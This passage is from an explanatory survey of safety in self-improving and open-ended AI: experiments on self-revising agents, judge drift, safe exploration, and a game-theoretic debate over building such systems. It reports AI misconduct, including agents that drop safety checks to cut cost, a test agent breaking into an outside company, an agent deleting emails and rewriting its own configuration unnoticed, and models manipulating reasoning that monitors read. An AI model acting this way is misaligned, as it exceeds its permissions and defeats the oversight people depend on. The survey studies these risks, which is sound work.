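A system that has stopped using a failed program must still choose which program to revise in search of a better one. Zhang and colleagues gave the editor either the failed program or the founder program to revise, with the same starting failures, tests and information about what had gone wrong. Neither version ran the founder automatically, but a third version revised the failed program and ran the founder whenever every candidate failed.

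Each condition covered 42 failed programs over six generations, or 252 program choices. The three original editors were Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder.

| Editor | Measure | Revise failed program | Revise founder | Revise failed program, run founder if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three original editors | Unsafe at end | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Three original editors | Correct choices | 140 | 212 | 252 |
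| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsafe at end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Correct choices | 245 | 243 | 252 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Unsafe at end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Correct choices | 239 | 249 | 252 |

Revising the founder helped the original editors a lot, probably because the founder already contains the checks that the failed program lacks. Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of the improvement. The two stronger editors repaired nearly everything whether they started from the founder or the failed program, but only returning to the founder kept the system correct in every generation while repairs were under way. A safety test run only at the end would not reveal this difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol finished with no unsafe programs in all three conditions.

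The missing check can be very small. In one case, a program reused a customer's consent after the customer had withdrawn it, because it never compared the consent's date, which served as a version number, with the current one. Adding that comparison fixed all the errors but raised the cost of the test's four requests from 16 units to 50.

### What safety cost in performance

Zhang and colleagues measured the overall cost in 288 matched histories of 12 generations. Savings are reductions in running cost compared with the founder.

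| Method | Fully correct at end, of 288 | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Revise current program, keep it if all fail | 193 | 60.9% |
| Revise founder, keep current program if all fail | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

Validated rollback saved about 17 percentage points less than the first method. The real loss is smaller, because some of the first method's 60.9% savings came from skipping necessary checks or permitted work. In the tasks about user consent, 60 of the 61 changes that made a program unsafe also made it cheaper. Blocking unauthorised actions prevented every violation but could not make a faulty program do the work it had left out.

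These figures exclude the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work before the next revision, testing cost more than it saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost with validated rollback, including tests, was 65% of the founder's. Frequent revision therefore makes safety relatively expensive, which is a problem for anyone who wants a system to improve itself as fast as possible.

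These experiments had unusually favourable conditions, with a correct founder, exact rules and reliable tests. Few developers could write equally exact rules for honesty or good medical advice. The losses are also not universal. In a smaller study of airline and retail assistants, optimising for efficiency did not clearly increase unauthorised actions. The assistants proposed such an action in 16 of 168 tests before six generations of changes and in 14 afterwards.

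### Long sequences and changing judges

Most of these experiments change one part of an agent at a time, but a real system might update its memory every hour, its tools every week and its weights every few months. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* treats it as an open question whether a protection that works at one checkpoint will survive a long sequence of different changes. It recommends examining whole sequences and lineages as well as individual versions and updates.

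Testing each version only against its predecessor can miss a slow decline in safety. Suppose each update lowers an agent's refusal rate for harmful requests by one percentage point, too little for a test of 300 requests to detect reliably. After 20 updates, the rate could fall from 98% to 78% without any update failing the test. Also comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline, provided the test still measured the same thing.

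That condition fails if the judge changes too. In some systems, a model's judgments help choose the data that trains its successor, which then makes the next judgments. If developers revise a judge using outputs it has already approved, they may reinforce its blind spots. For example, suppose the true share of unsafe responses rises from 5% to 10%, while the share of those that the judge detects falls from 80% to 30%. The measured rate of unsafe responses then falls from 4% to 3%, even though the true rate has doubled.

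Freezing the judge would prevent this drift, but the experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that relying on old evaluations is dangerous when the rules change. People could instead approve each change to the judge, and the old and new versions could both score the same sample of responses. Different scores would show that the standard had changed, though people would still have to decide which judge was right.

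## Whether an open-ended search can be steered

The agents in the previous section lost safeguards while working towards fixed goals, such as completing tasks more cheaply. An open-ended search has no such goal, so its designers can't steer it by correcting the goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether designers can steer it another way without losing the creativity that makes it useful. They give few answers but propose a list of experiments.

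### What designers want, what the search rewards and what agents pursue

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including the unstated wish that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the search rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

Their main example treats biological evolution as if someone had started it to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which seem unrelated to that aim, yet it produced humans. Humans don't pursue reproduction for its own sake. Sexual desire led their ancestors to reproduce, but many people now satisfy it while using birth control. Hunger once kept people alive, but in rich countries obesity now kills more people than starvation does.

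Most safety research tries to make all three levels match. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the mismatch in humans has been good, because love, justice and creativity would disappear if people cared only about having as many children as possible. Designers of open-ended systems might therefore want their agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

This isn't very reassuring, because humans judge the outcome by human values. In the analogy, the designer is in evolution's position. Agents that outgrew their incentives might come to care about justice, or about something pointless or harmful, and the designer would not control which. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable agent could have almost any goal. They add that capable agents may be more likely to reach moral views like ours if ethics consists of objective truths, but philosophers disagree about whether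 it does.

In ordinary optimisation, the reward usually expresses the designer's aim directly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy, and if the classifier does badly on dark photographs, they add more of those. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Suppose a designer wants robots that cooperate, and has them compete for energy in a simulated world, hoping that cooperation will emerge. If the robots learn to steal instead, it isn't clear what to change. More energy might make theft unnecessary, or it might support a larger population with more thieves. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

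Testing a change is also slow and expensive, because the designer has to run the search again to see the effect. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. At that price, comparing ten sets of incentives, with three runs of each to allow for chance, would cost $660,000.

Experience with animals suggests that it's easier to shape an agent than a whole system. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and failed to control it. A breeder can inspect each animal and choose which ones reproduce, but nobody could do that with the toads.

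### Forking a run

A designer's control over a search depends partly on how much of the outcome is due to chance. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, then making copies that continue with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar results, their shared history largely determined the outcome. If the results differ widely, a safe result in one run is weak evidence that another run will be safe.

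Forking from several points can also show when an outcome became likely. Suppose a search has produced agents that deceive their testers, and researchers restart it 20 times from each of three saved points. Deception reappears in 2 copies from generation 10, 3 from generation 30, and 17 from generation 40. Something between generations 30 and 40 probably made deception likely, so the researchers should look there for the cause. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) applies this kind of experiment to evolutionary algorithms to find potentiating events, which are events that make a later outcome more likely.

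*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) uses a control that any test of steering needs. In one experiment, the researchers copy the state of a simulated world and put up a temporary wall in one copy but not the other. Two copies without a wall would also drift apart, so the researchers subtract that divergence to find the effect of the wall. Without such a control, a designer who added a safety rule might credit it with a change that would have happened anyway.

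Chance can also matter more at some stages than at others. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), different self-copying programs competed to become the ancestor of a population, and the same three programs or their close relatives won in most populations. The ancestor strongly influenced what evolved later. If AI agents behave similarly, choosing the starting agent is one of the better ways for a designer to steer the search.

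These experiments studied artificial life and evolutionary algorithms. There is less evidence about agents built on foundation models. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached similar scores on one benchmark, but agents with similar scores can differ in how they work and how safe they are.

### Learned incentives, human choice and interpretability

Another proposal is to train a controller that sets the rewards for an open-ended search. The controller receives an exact description of the desired agents and learns from how well the resulting agents match it. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that this leaves out the difficult problem of writing the description, but the experiment would show whether anyone can steer an open-ended search at all.

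The hyperagents that rewrote their own rule for choosing parents were a small step in this direction, though their rule did no better than the human-written one. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution* looks for suitable rules for the simulated world itself. For one type of world, the researchers test all 262,144 rules that 18 bits can encode and rank them by how much histories diverge. Researchers are still a long way from being able to ask for agents that cooperate.

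People can also steer a search by choosing which results it builds on, as users of the website Picbreeder did when evolving pictures. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) adds human choice to quality-diversity search for design problems. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human choices made a novelty search more efficient, and they ask whether such choices could also make the results safer.

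The obstacle to steering an open-ended search is its scale. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) reports that FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing objects into bins. A person who spent 30 seconds judging each iteration would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

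Ecoffet and colleagues suggested using a model of human preferences to guide the search. Automated Capability Discovery and Rainbow Teaming similarly use judge models, which makes large searches practical, but errors in the judge's ratings also affect the direction of the search.

In their 2020 agenda, Ecoffet and colleagues also called for automatic interpretability, meaning methods that explain how an unfamiliar system works without much human effort. They worried that a search might invent new kinds of neural network, which could be as hard to understand as the brain. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids part of this problem because it changes only the code around its foundation model, and people can read that code.

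The foundation model itself remains hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues hope that AI systems can produce explanations that improve as the systems they explain become more complex. They admit this is a lot to ask, because explaining an open-ended system could eventually require being able to explain anything. They also suggest designing systems partly to teach people what the systems have found.

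### Finding good solutions without testing dangerous ones

The most demanding experiment on the list is selective discovery, which means finding good solutions without ever evaluating a dangerous one. In the MAP-Elites version, the designer lists wanted and forbidden cells. The search must find high-scoring solutions for all the wanted cells and none for the forbidden ones, and the designer can influence it only by choosing which cells to build on. In a simpler version, a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without testing any that crash into a wall.

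Avoiding dangerous evaluations matters because a test can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Robotics researchers have tried something close to the simpler version. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, had a simulated six-legged robot learn to walk inside a safe circle with a radius of 2 metres:

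1. Neural networks learn from the robot's past movements to predict where a new one will take it.
2. A quality-diversity search uses these predictions to build an imagined archive of promising movements.
3. A filter removes movements that look unsafe from the robot's current position. It becomes stricter near the edge of the circle.
4. The robot tries the most novel movement that remains. The search then considers it for the real archive.
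5. If the robot leaves the circle anyway, it stops exploring and uses the movement from the real archive that is most likely to bring it back.

In runs of 10,000 movements, the robot took an average of 908 steps outside the circle with an ordinary quality-diversity search, and about 1,040 with a search that used predictions but no safety filter. Adding the filter and the recovery rule reduced the average to 1.0. The resulting archive was slightly better than the one from the search with predictions alone, so the safety measures did not reduce variety.

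However, the average of 1.0 comes mostly from one bad run. The standard deviation over the ten runs was 2.8, which is possible only if a single run accounted for at least eight of the ten steps outside. At least seven runs had no steps outside, and someone who saw only those would have thought the method perfect.

In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a real four-legged robot for two hours at a time. Without the recovery rule, the robot left the training area after an average of about 100 movements, even when it used predictions, and the run ended. With the rule, it averaged 1,400 movements, but only 600 when it also used predictions, because they took time to compute.

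Recovery was therefore essential, but it works only if mistakes are reversible. A robot that steps over a line can walk back, but an agent can't take back a password it has published. Recovery also comes after the unsafe movement, so it doesn't meet the original standard of never evaluating an unsafe movement.

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon et al., 2022) used MAP-Elites to plan the movements of a simulated double pendulum. The pendulum earned more reward the higher it swung, but it was supposed to stay below a certain height. Avoiding plans that a learned model predicted to be unsafe cut the share of time above the limit from 25.6% to 1.1%, but also lowered the average reward from 2.12 to 1.64. A planner that applied the same kind of check to random plans also spent 1.1% of the time above the limit, so the improvement in safety came from the check and did not depend on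 MAP-Elites.

All of these experiments relied on a clear definition of danger. Lim and colleagues gave the robot the boundaries of the safe area, and Paolo and colleagues specified the height limit. Nobody has an equally clear boundary for text or code. Ecoffet and colleagues hoped that a search could avoid forbidden cells by using the similarity in meaning between cells. But in Rainbow Teaming, a prompt that worked in one category of harm often needed only small changes to work in another. Wanted and forbidden cells may therefore be close together, and avoiding the forbidden ones could remove the stepping stones to the wanted ones.

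### Safety at every exchange

Hughes and colleagues also consider the people around the search. They describe knowledge growing through several exchanges: AI systems build on AI results, people try to understand those results, AI systems learn from people, and people build on one another's work. Each exchange is an opportunity to add a safety method. For instance, developers could limit how a system explores, give users ways to redirect it, and help people understand what it produces. Governments would need to adapt quickly to unexpected results. Exchanges that are safe separately may cause new problems together, so Hughes and colleagues also want ways to detect and respond to those problems.

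They argue that many of these measures would also make the systems more useful. A search covering all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems, so mathematicians would need to direct it even if safety were not a concern. A system is also, by definition, no longer open-ended for people who can't follow its results.

That argument is stronger for usefulness than for safety. A system can keep running after people have stopped understanding it, even if we no longer call it open-ended. A result can also be easy to learn from and still dangerous, such as a clear recipe for a poison. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct a system effectively towards a goal while keeping it open-ended.

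### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues first argued in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that researchers must address the risks of open-ended systems before anyone deploys them on a large scale. In the 2026 version, they list seven risks and say that these differ in kind from the risks of ordinary AI systems. One way to test this claim is to ask whether each risk would disappear if the system had a fixed goal. The last column gives the results of this test, which is not part of their paper.

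| Risk | Main remedies proposed | Would a fixed goal remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Continuous monitoring, limits on real-world actions | Partly |
| Loss of control in exchange for creativity | Limits on exploration that change with the system | Largely |
| Misalignment | Alignment training that continues as the system changes | No |
| Results that are hard to trace or reproduce | Readable reasoning, limits on complexity | No |
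| Wasted resources | Adjustable budgets | Partly |
| Harm to society | Audits, human oversight, public consultation | No |
| Trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety | An explicit choice for each application | Partly |

Unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness, which guarantees surprises but doesn't say how many of them will be dangerous.

A system can become misaligned over time without being open-ended, as the agents that optimised fixed scores did. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their formal account of misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their real-world examples also come from agents they don't consider fully open-ended. In one report, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. In another, it set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody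 noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These incidents are good reasons to worry about agents that run for a long time or modify themselves, whether or not they are open-ended.

Poor reproducibility is also a problem for searches with a fixed score. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) reports that some of the solutions MAP-Elites kept had scored well by luck and did worse when retested. Accepting only reliable solutions from the start held back exploration, so it seemed better to accept promising ones and retest them later. An archive that records every lineage can make results easier to trace than they are in ordinary training, which adjusts huge numbers of weights at once.

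FunSearch, the example of wasted resources, also had a score to maximise. But an open-ended search may be harder to budget for, because nobody knows in advance what it will find or when.

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. The robot experiments support this only in part. Predictions more than halved the number of movements that Smith and colleagues' robot could make in two hours. But Lim and colleagues improved both safety and variety with the same number of movements, so the trade-off doesn't always hold.

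Loss of control is the risk most specific to open-ended search, and one proposed remedy shows why it is hard to avoid. Sheth and colleagues suggest allowing exploration only within a certain distance of behaviour that people know to be safe. Suppose the limit is 1 unit. If only the original safe behaviours count, the search can never go more than 1 unit beyond them and will probably run out of interesting things to find. If every new behaviour that passes a safety test also counts, the search could be 100 units away after 100 steps, where the test may no longer work. People could approve each extension of the safe area, but then the search could expand only as fast as they could review it.

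The paper is also inconsistent about how early the safety work must come. Its title refers to deployment, but its position statement uses the phrase "before further development", which could rule out some of the experiments needed to study the risks. In response to the objection that too much caution would slow useful research, Sheth and colleagues say they don't want to restrict development broadly. Deployment is the more practical deadline for most systems, but agents that can do harm during a test need effective containment before their first run.

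## The argument over building self-improving systems for the sake of safety

Jeff Clune helped write the 2020 safety agenda for open-ended AI and knows the worries about such systems well, but he has concluded that people who care about safety should help build self-improving AI. He explains why in an essay written after he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence (usually called Recursive), a company that aims to create such AI.

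### Clune's three reasons

Clune's first reason is that the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide food, water and education for everyone, and meet people's needs without destroying ecosystems. His second reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is work to make it safe. The third is that open-ended algorithms and recursive self-improvement can themselves make AI development safer.

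Clune has an obvious commercial interest. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that the funding round valued the company at $4.65 billion, and that the company's announcement called self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence". A founder in his position would find it hard to conclude that the work should stop. But it would be unfair to dismiss the essay as marketing, because Clune was warning about AI before the company existed. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* calling for humanity to prioritise AI safety, and he has advised American, European and Canadian officials on the risks.

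In the essay, Clune promises to prioritise safety and to increase that effort "as needed", but he doesn't say what test result or level of risk would make Recursive stop.

The first reason also leaves out the comparison between building superintelligence now and building it later. Suppose that building it now carries a 10% chance of disaster and building it ten years later carries a 5% chance (both figures are invented). The benefits might outweigh the risks in both cases. The choice would then depend on whether ten years of lost benefits, including the deaths of people AI could have cured, matter more than halving the risk. If someone else will build it anyway, one company can't bring about that delay by waiting, so the first reason depends heavily on the second.

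### What the safety research supports

To support the third reason, Clune cites Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play, which automatically search for a model's surprising abilities and failures. He says such methods can help developers understand weaknesses and automatically patch them. The evidence is much stronger for finding weaknesses than for patching them, since a new search still found weaknesses in the model repaired in Rainbow Teaming.

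None of the three methods requires a model to modify itself or design its successor. The search changes the prompts, tasks or strategies, while the foundation models that write and judge them stay fixed. The methods therefore support open-ended search as a safety tool, which is much less controversial than recursive self-improvement.

People promoting the company sometimes blur this difference. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, for example, describes Rainbow Teaming as two AI systems that evolve together, although only the prompts evolved.

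A better argument for the third reason is that stronger systems may need stronger testers. Automated Capability Discovery found far more kinds of task when a different model wrote the tests, and stronger attackers produced more robust defenders in self-play. If AI systems improve faster than people can build tests for them, self-improving testers might be the only ones able to keep up.

Some work is closer to what Recursive wants to build. The Darwin Gödel Machine modified its own code to reduce a fault, and automated researchers have repaired known failures in other models. Four Recursive employees co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the company's investors.

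But the automated researchers were Claude models that did not change themselves, so their success supports using capable fixed models for safety research. The Darwin Gödel Machine did change itself, and its highest-scoring solution did not fix the problem it targeted. A developer who needs a stronger tester can use a larger model or train a model for the job, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Self-improvement becomes necessary for safety only if these options fall behind, and nobody has shown that they will.

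Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, welcomes help from capable AI but thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction. The people who create the automated alignment researcher are doing the last alignment work that people will ever do. If they get it wrong, the system's later research can't be trusted to correct the mistake. He doubts that they can get it right with so little idea of what might happen afterwards.

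### Whether someone will build it anyway

Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, also offers a game for testing the second reason. Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to only the player who starts, but causes expected damage r to both. If r is 3/4, for example, the expected damage to each player from a project is three quarters of the benefit to its owner.

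The result depends on whether two projects are more dangerous than one. The risks might add up, so that a second project doubles the expected damage. At the other extreme, self-improvement might either always end in disaster or never do so, whoever starts it, in which case a second project would add no risk. The table gives one player's payoff in each case.

| This player | Other player | Risks add up | Risks don't add up |
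|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Starts | Doesn't start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Doesn't start | Starts | −r | −r |
| Doesn't start | Doesn't start | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. Conitzer works through three values:

- With r = 1/4, both players start and each gets 1/2, so both are better off than if neither had started.
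- With r = 3/4, both still start, but each gets −1/2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's best choice leads to a result that both would like to avoid.
- With r = 3/2, starting costs a player more than it brings in, so neither should start even if the other does.

The argument that someone will do it anyway is irrelevant in these cases, because a player's best choice never depends on what the other does. It matters when the two players' risks aren't additive. With r = 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A player who refrains gets 0 if the other also refrains, but −3/2 if the other starts. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both starting and neither starting, though both players prefer the second. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

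Conitzer compares AI companies to two people who rent separate halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if either lights one, the whole house may burn down. Someone whose neighbour is already burning candles gains nothing by not lighting their own, yet both would be better off if neither lit any. He thinks they could get into this position gradually, if they were used to lighting small, fairly safe candles and then only large ones were on sale. AI companies may similarly expect one another to go ahead with self-improvement because they have always gone ahead with everything else.

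The truth probably lies between the two extremes, as Conitzer says. The middle column below applies the same reasoning to a case he does not work out, where the second project adds half as much risk as the first.

| Result | Risks add up | Second project adds half | Risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start and gain | r below 0.5 | r below 0.67 | r below 1 |
| Both start and lose | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | never |
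| Both start or neither does | never | 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
| Neither starts | r above 1 | r above 2 | never |

The model also indicates how sure a player must be that the other will start. Take the case most favourable to the inevitability argument, where the risks don't add up, and let p be the chance that the other player starts if this one refrains. Starting gives 1 − r and refraining gives −rp on average, so starting is better only if:

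1 − r > −rp, which means p > 1 − 1/r

A builder of a more dangerous technology must be more certain that restraint would achieve nothing. When r = 3/2, p must be more than one third, but it must be more than 90% when r = 10 and more than 99% when r = 100.

Clune says he is nearly certain that humanity will eventually build self-improving AI, but he is much less certain about when. He gave about a 10% chance of it within two years and 50% within five, in an interview reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). That leaves a good deal of time in which restraint by leading companies might matter, even if someone eventually builds it.

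Moving first can also help a player who wants to avoid a race. The players in Conitzer's game choose at the same time, but suppose one chose first and the other could see the choice. In the Stag Hunt, the first player should refrain, because the second will then do better by refraining too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player will start regardless, so the first might as well start. Restraint is harder to demonstrate in practice, because a company that has not started yet can still start later.

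Clune's argument rests partly on the hope that careful builders will make the technology safer, but in the model r is the same for every builder. Suppose a careless project has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 10% chance. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, compared with 30% if only the careless project goes ahead.

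The careful project could still reduce the total risk in two ways. It could replace the careless project, which would leave a risk of 10%. Or the careless builder could adopt its safety methods. If that cut the careless project's risk to 15%, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 23.5%. A group that developed the same methods without building a system of its own would lower the total further, to 15%. So the second reason justifies founding a company only if it will displace more dangerous ones or can learn things about safety that nobody could learn from outside.

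### Stopping, or continuing with caution

Anthony Aguirre thinks nobody should build fully autonomous self-improving systems. He is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, he calls the attempt "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries mainly about speed, because AI works much faster than people and the process accelerates as AI takes over more of the research.

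In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Aguirre says that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for self-improvement and push for a binding law that makes its competitors stop too. The second demand answers the inevitability argument, because a law can give each company a reason to refrain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = 3/4, a player gains only 1/4 by starting, so any penalty larger than that makes restraint the better choice. In the Stag Hunt, a law could work by assuring each player that the other will refrain. Either way, someone has to be able to detect violations, and a national law would not bind companies abroad.

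Anthropic has said it would slow down or temporarily pause if its global competitors did so in a way that others could verify, according to the Los Angeles Times. Verification matters so much because a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would be tempted to break that promise, although a player in a Stag Hunt should keep it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI development to continue with caution. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. He recommends strengthening alignment, monitoring and human oversight while development continues, and coordinating a slowdown when developers need time to gain confidence in their safety measures. He also wants today's voluntary safety frameworks to become widely required standards, perhaps with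 outside auditors. OpenAI's immediate aim is an automated researcher that advances alignment research while people remain involved.

This is a conditional version of Clune's third reason. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet see a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement while keeping the systems aligned. Pachocki also expects that reading a model's written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring, because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. If so, a company that set its pace by its confidence in safety would probably have to slow down as its models improved. But the company would still be judging its own confidence at a time when slowing down could mean losing its lead, so outside auditors would help.

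*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, agrees that people must keep practical control over AI companies and supports laws to ensure it. But its author fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to restrictions on any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Future of Life Institute presents this as proof that self-improvement has dramatically accelerated AI development. Sceptics quoted by Hyperdimensional reply that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. The doubling is worth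 taking seriously, but it is unclear how much of it comes from AI doing the research.

### Doubts that it will work

Many researchers doubt that self-improvement will take off at all. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises their case in three points. Systems that train on their own output without an outside signal get worse. Even with an outside signal, limits on computing power and other physical constraints may prevent runaway growth. Current systems also lack research taste, the ability to pick problems worth working on.

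Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results, so an open-ended process may stall after its first loop. Stalling would be safer than continuing, because a system that evaluates its results poorly could build on its mistakes.

Recursive offered some evidence against the sceptics in October 2026, when it released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a system called the Eureka Machine helped develop nearly every part of the process that built Flint. The system proposes, implements and tests ideas, then uses the results to decide what to try next. For example, it searched for a design that would run fast on a laptop. It later compressed a part of the model that developers usually leave alone, then added a training stage to recover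 the lost accuracy. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026) notes that the benchmark scores are the company's own.

Flint is a good demonstration of automated engineering, but it does not demonstrate recursive self-improvement. The Eureka Machine produced a small model that, as Recursive acknowledges, may need more guidance than larger commercial ones. The process would be recursive if work on Flint made the Eureka Machine better at producing the next model, which is the company's stated aim.

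Recursive lists six evaluations for Flint, which test coding and instruction following. They don't measure how the model handles harmful requests, or whether automated changes to its training introduced new faults. Clune and his colleagues invented some of the best-known tools for finding such failures. The company could support Clune's third reason with little effort by publishing what those tools find in each new model.

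If the sceptics are right, the danger of runaway improvement is small, but so is the chance of the benefits Clune describes in his first reason. However, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that none of the results behind their case rules out large effects from modest self-improvement under human direction, which is roughly what leading companies do now.

### Where to draw a line

Any rule about self-improvement has to define it, and companies define it differently. The Los Angeles Times reports that some count any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others count only a fully autonomous process. A ban based on the broader definition would cover work that companies have done for years, while one based on the narrower definition might not apply until people had already lost control.

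Conitzer saw the difficulty at an October event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to understanding in depth how to align advanced AI. Someone also wanted assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members disagreed because they imagined three different outcomes:

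- a much more powerful version of today's AI, still mostly confined to computers
- AI that runs factories and robots but thinks in terms people can understand
- AI whose thinking people can't follow at all

Better cybersecurity would help a lot with the first outcome but hardly at all with the third. Since nobody knows which outcome to expect, nobody can reliably estimate r, and Conitzer concludes that no one is entitled to call self-improvement "safe", a word he notes appears on Recursive's website.

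The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is trying to develop guidance with developers and researchers. It reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the institute's series, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

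A threshold is of little use without measurements. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that companies do not systematically report three basic quantities: how much of their research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, and how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas generated by AI.

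The third, the origin of ideas, would probably be the most informative. Several companies already say that AI writes most of their new code, yet Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A threshold based on the share of code written by AI would therefore fail to distinguish systems that only write code from systems that do independent research. The origin of ideas is harder to measure, though, because a person and an AI may develop an idea together.

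Sarma and colleagues also point out a danger that doesn't depend on any threshold. AI research agents already have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, much as a trusted employee does. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the models it helps build.

Other proposals would start with disclosure and basic controls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends safeguards for when AI agents significantly speed up AI development. Developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance to start unauthorised training runs. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls on Congress to require incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how companies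 manage these risks. It also proposes giving at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would advise officials and companies.

Reporting rules would make it easier for each company to see what the others are doing, although they would not stop anyone from building a self-improving system. In a Stag Hunt, that knowledge could be enough to make restraint the sensible choice.
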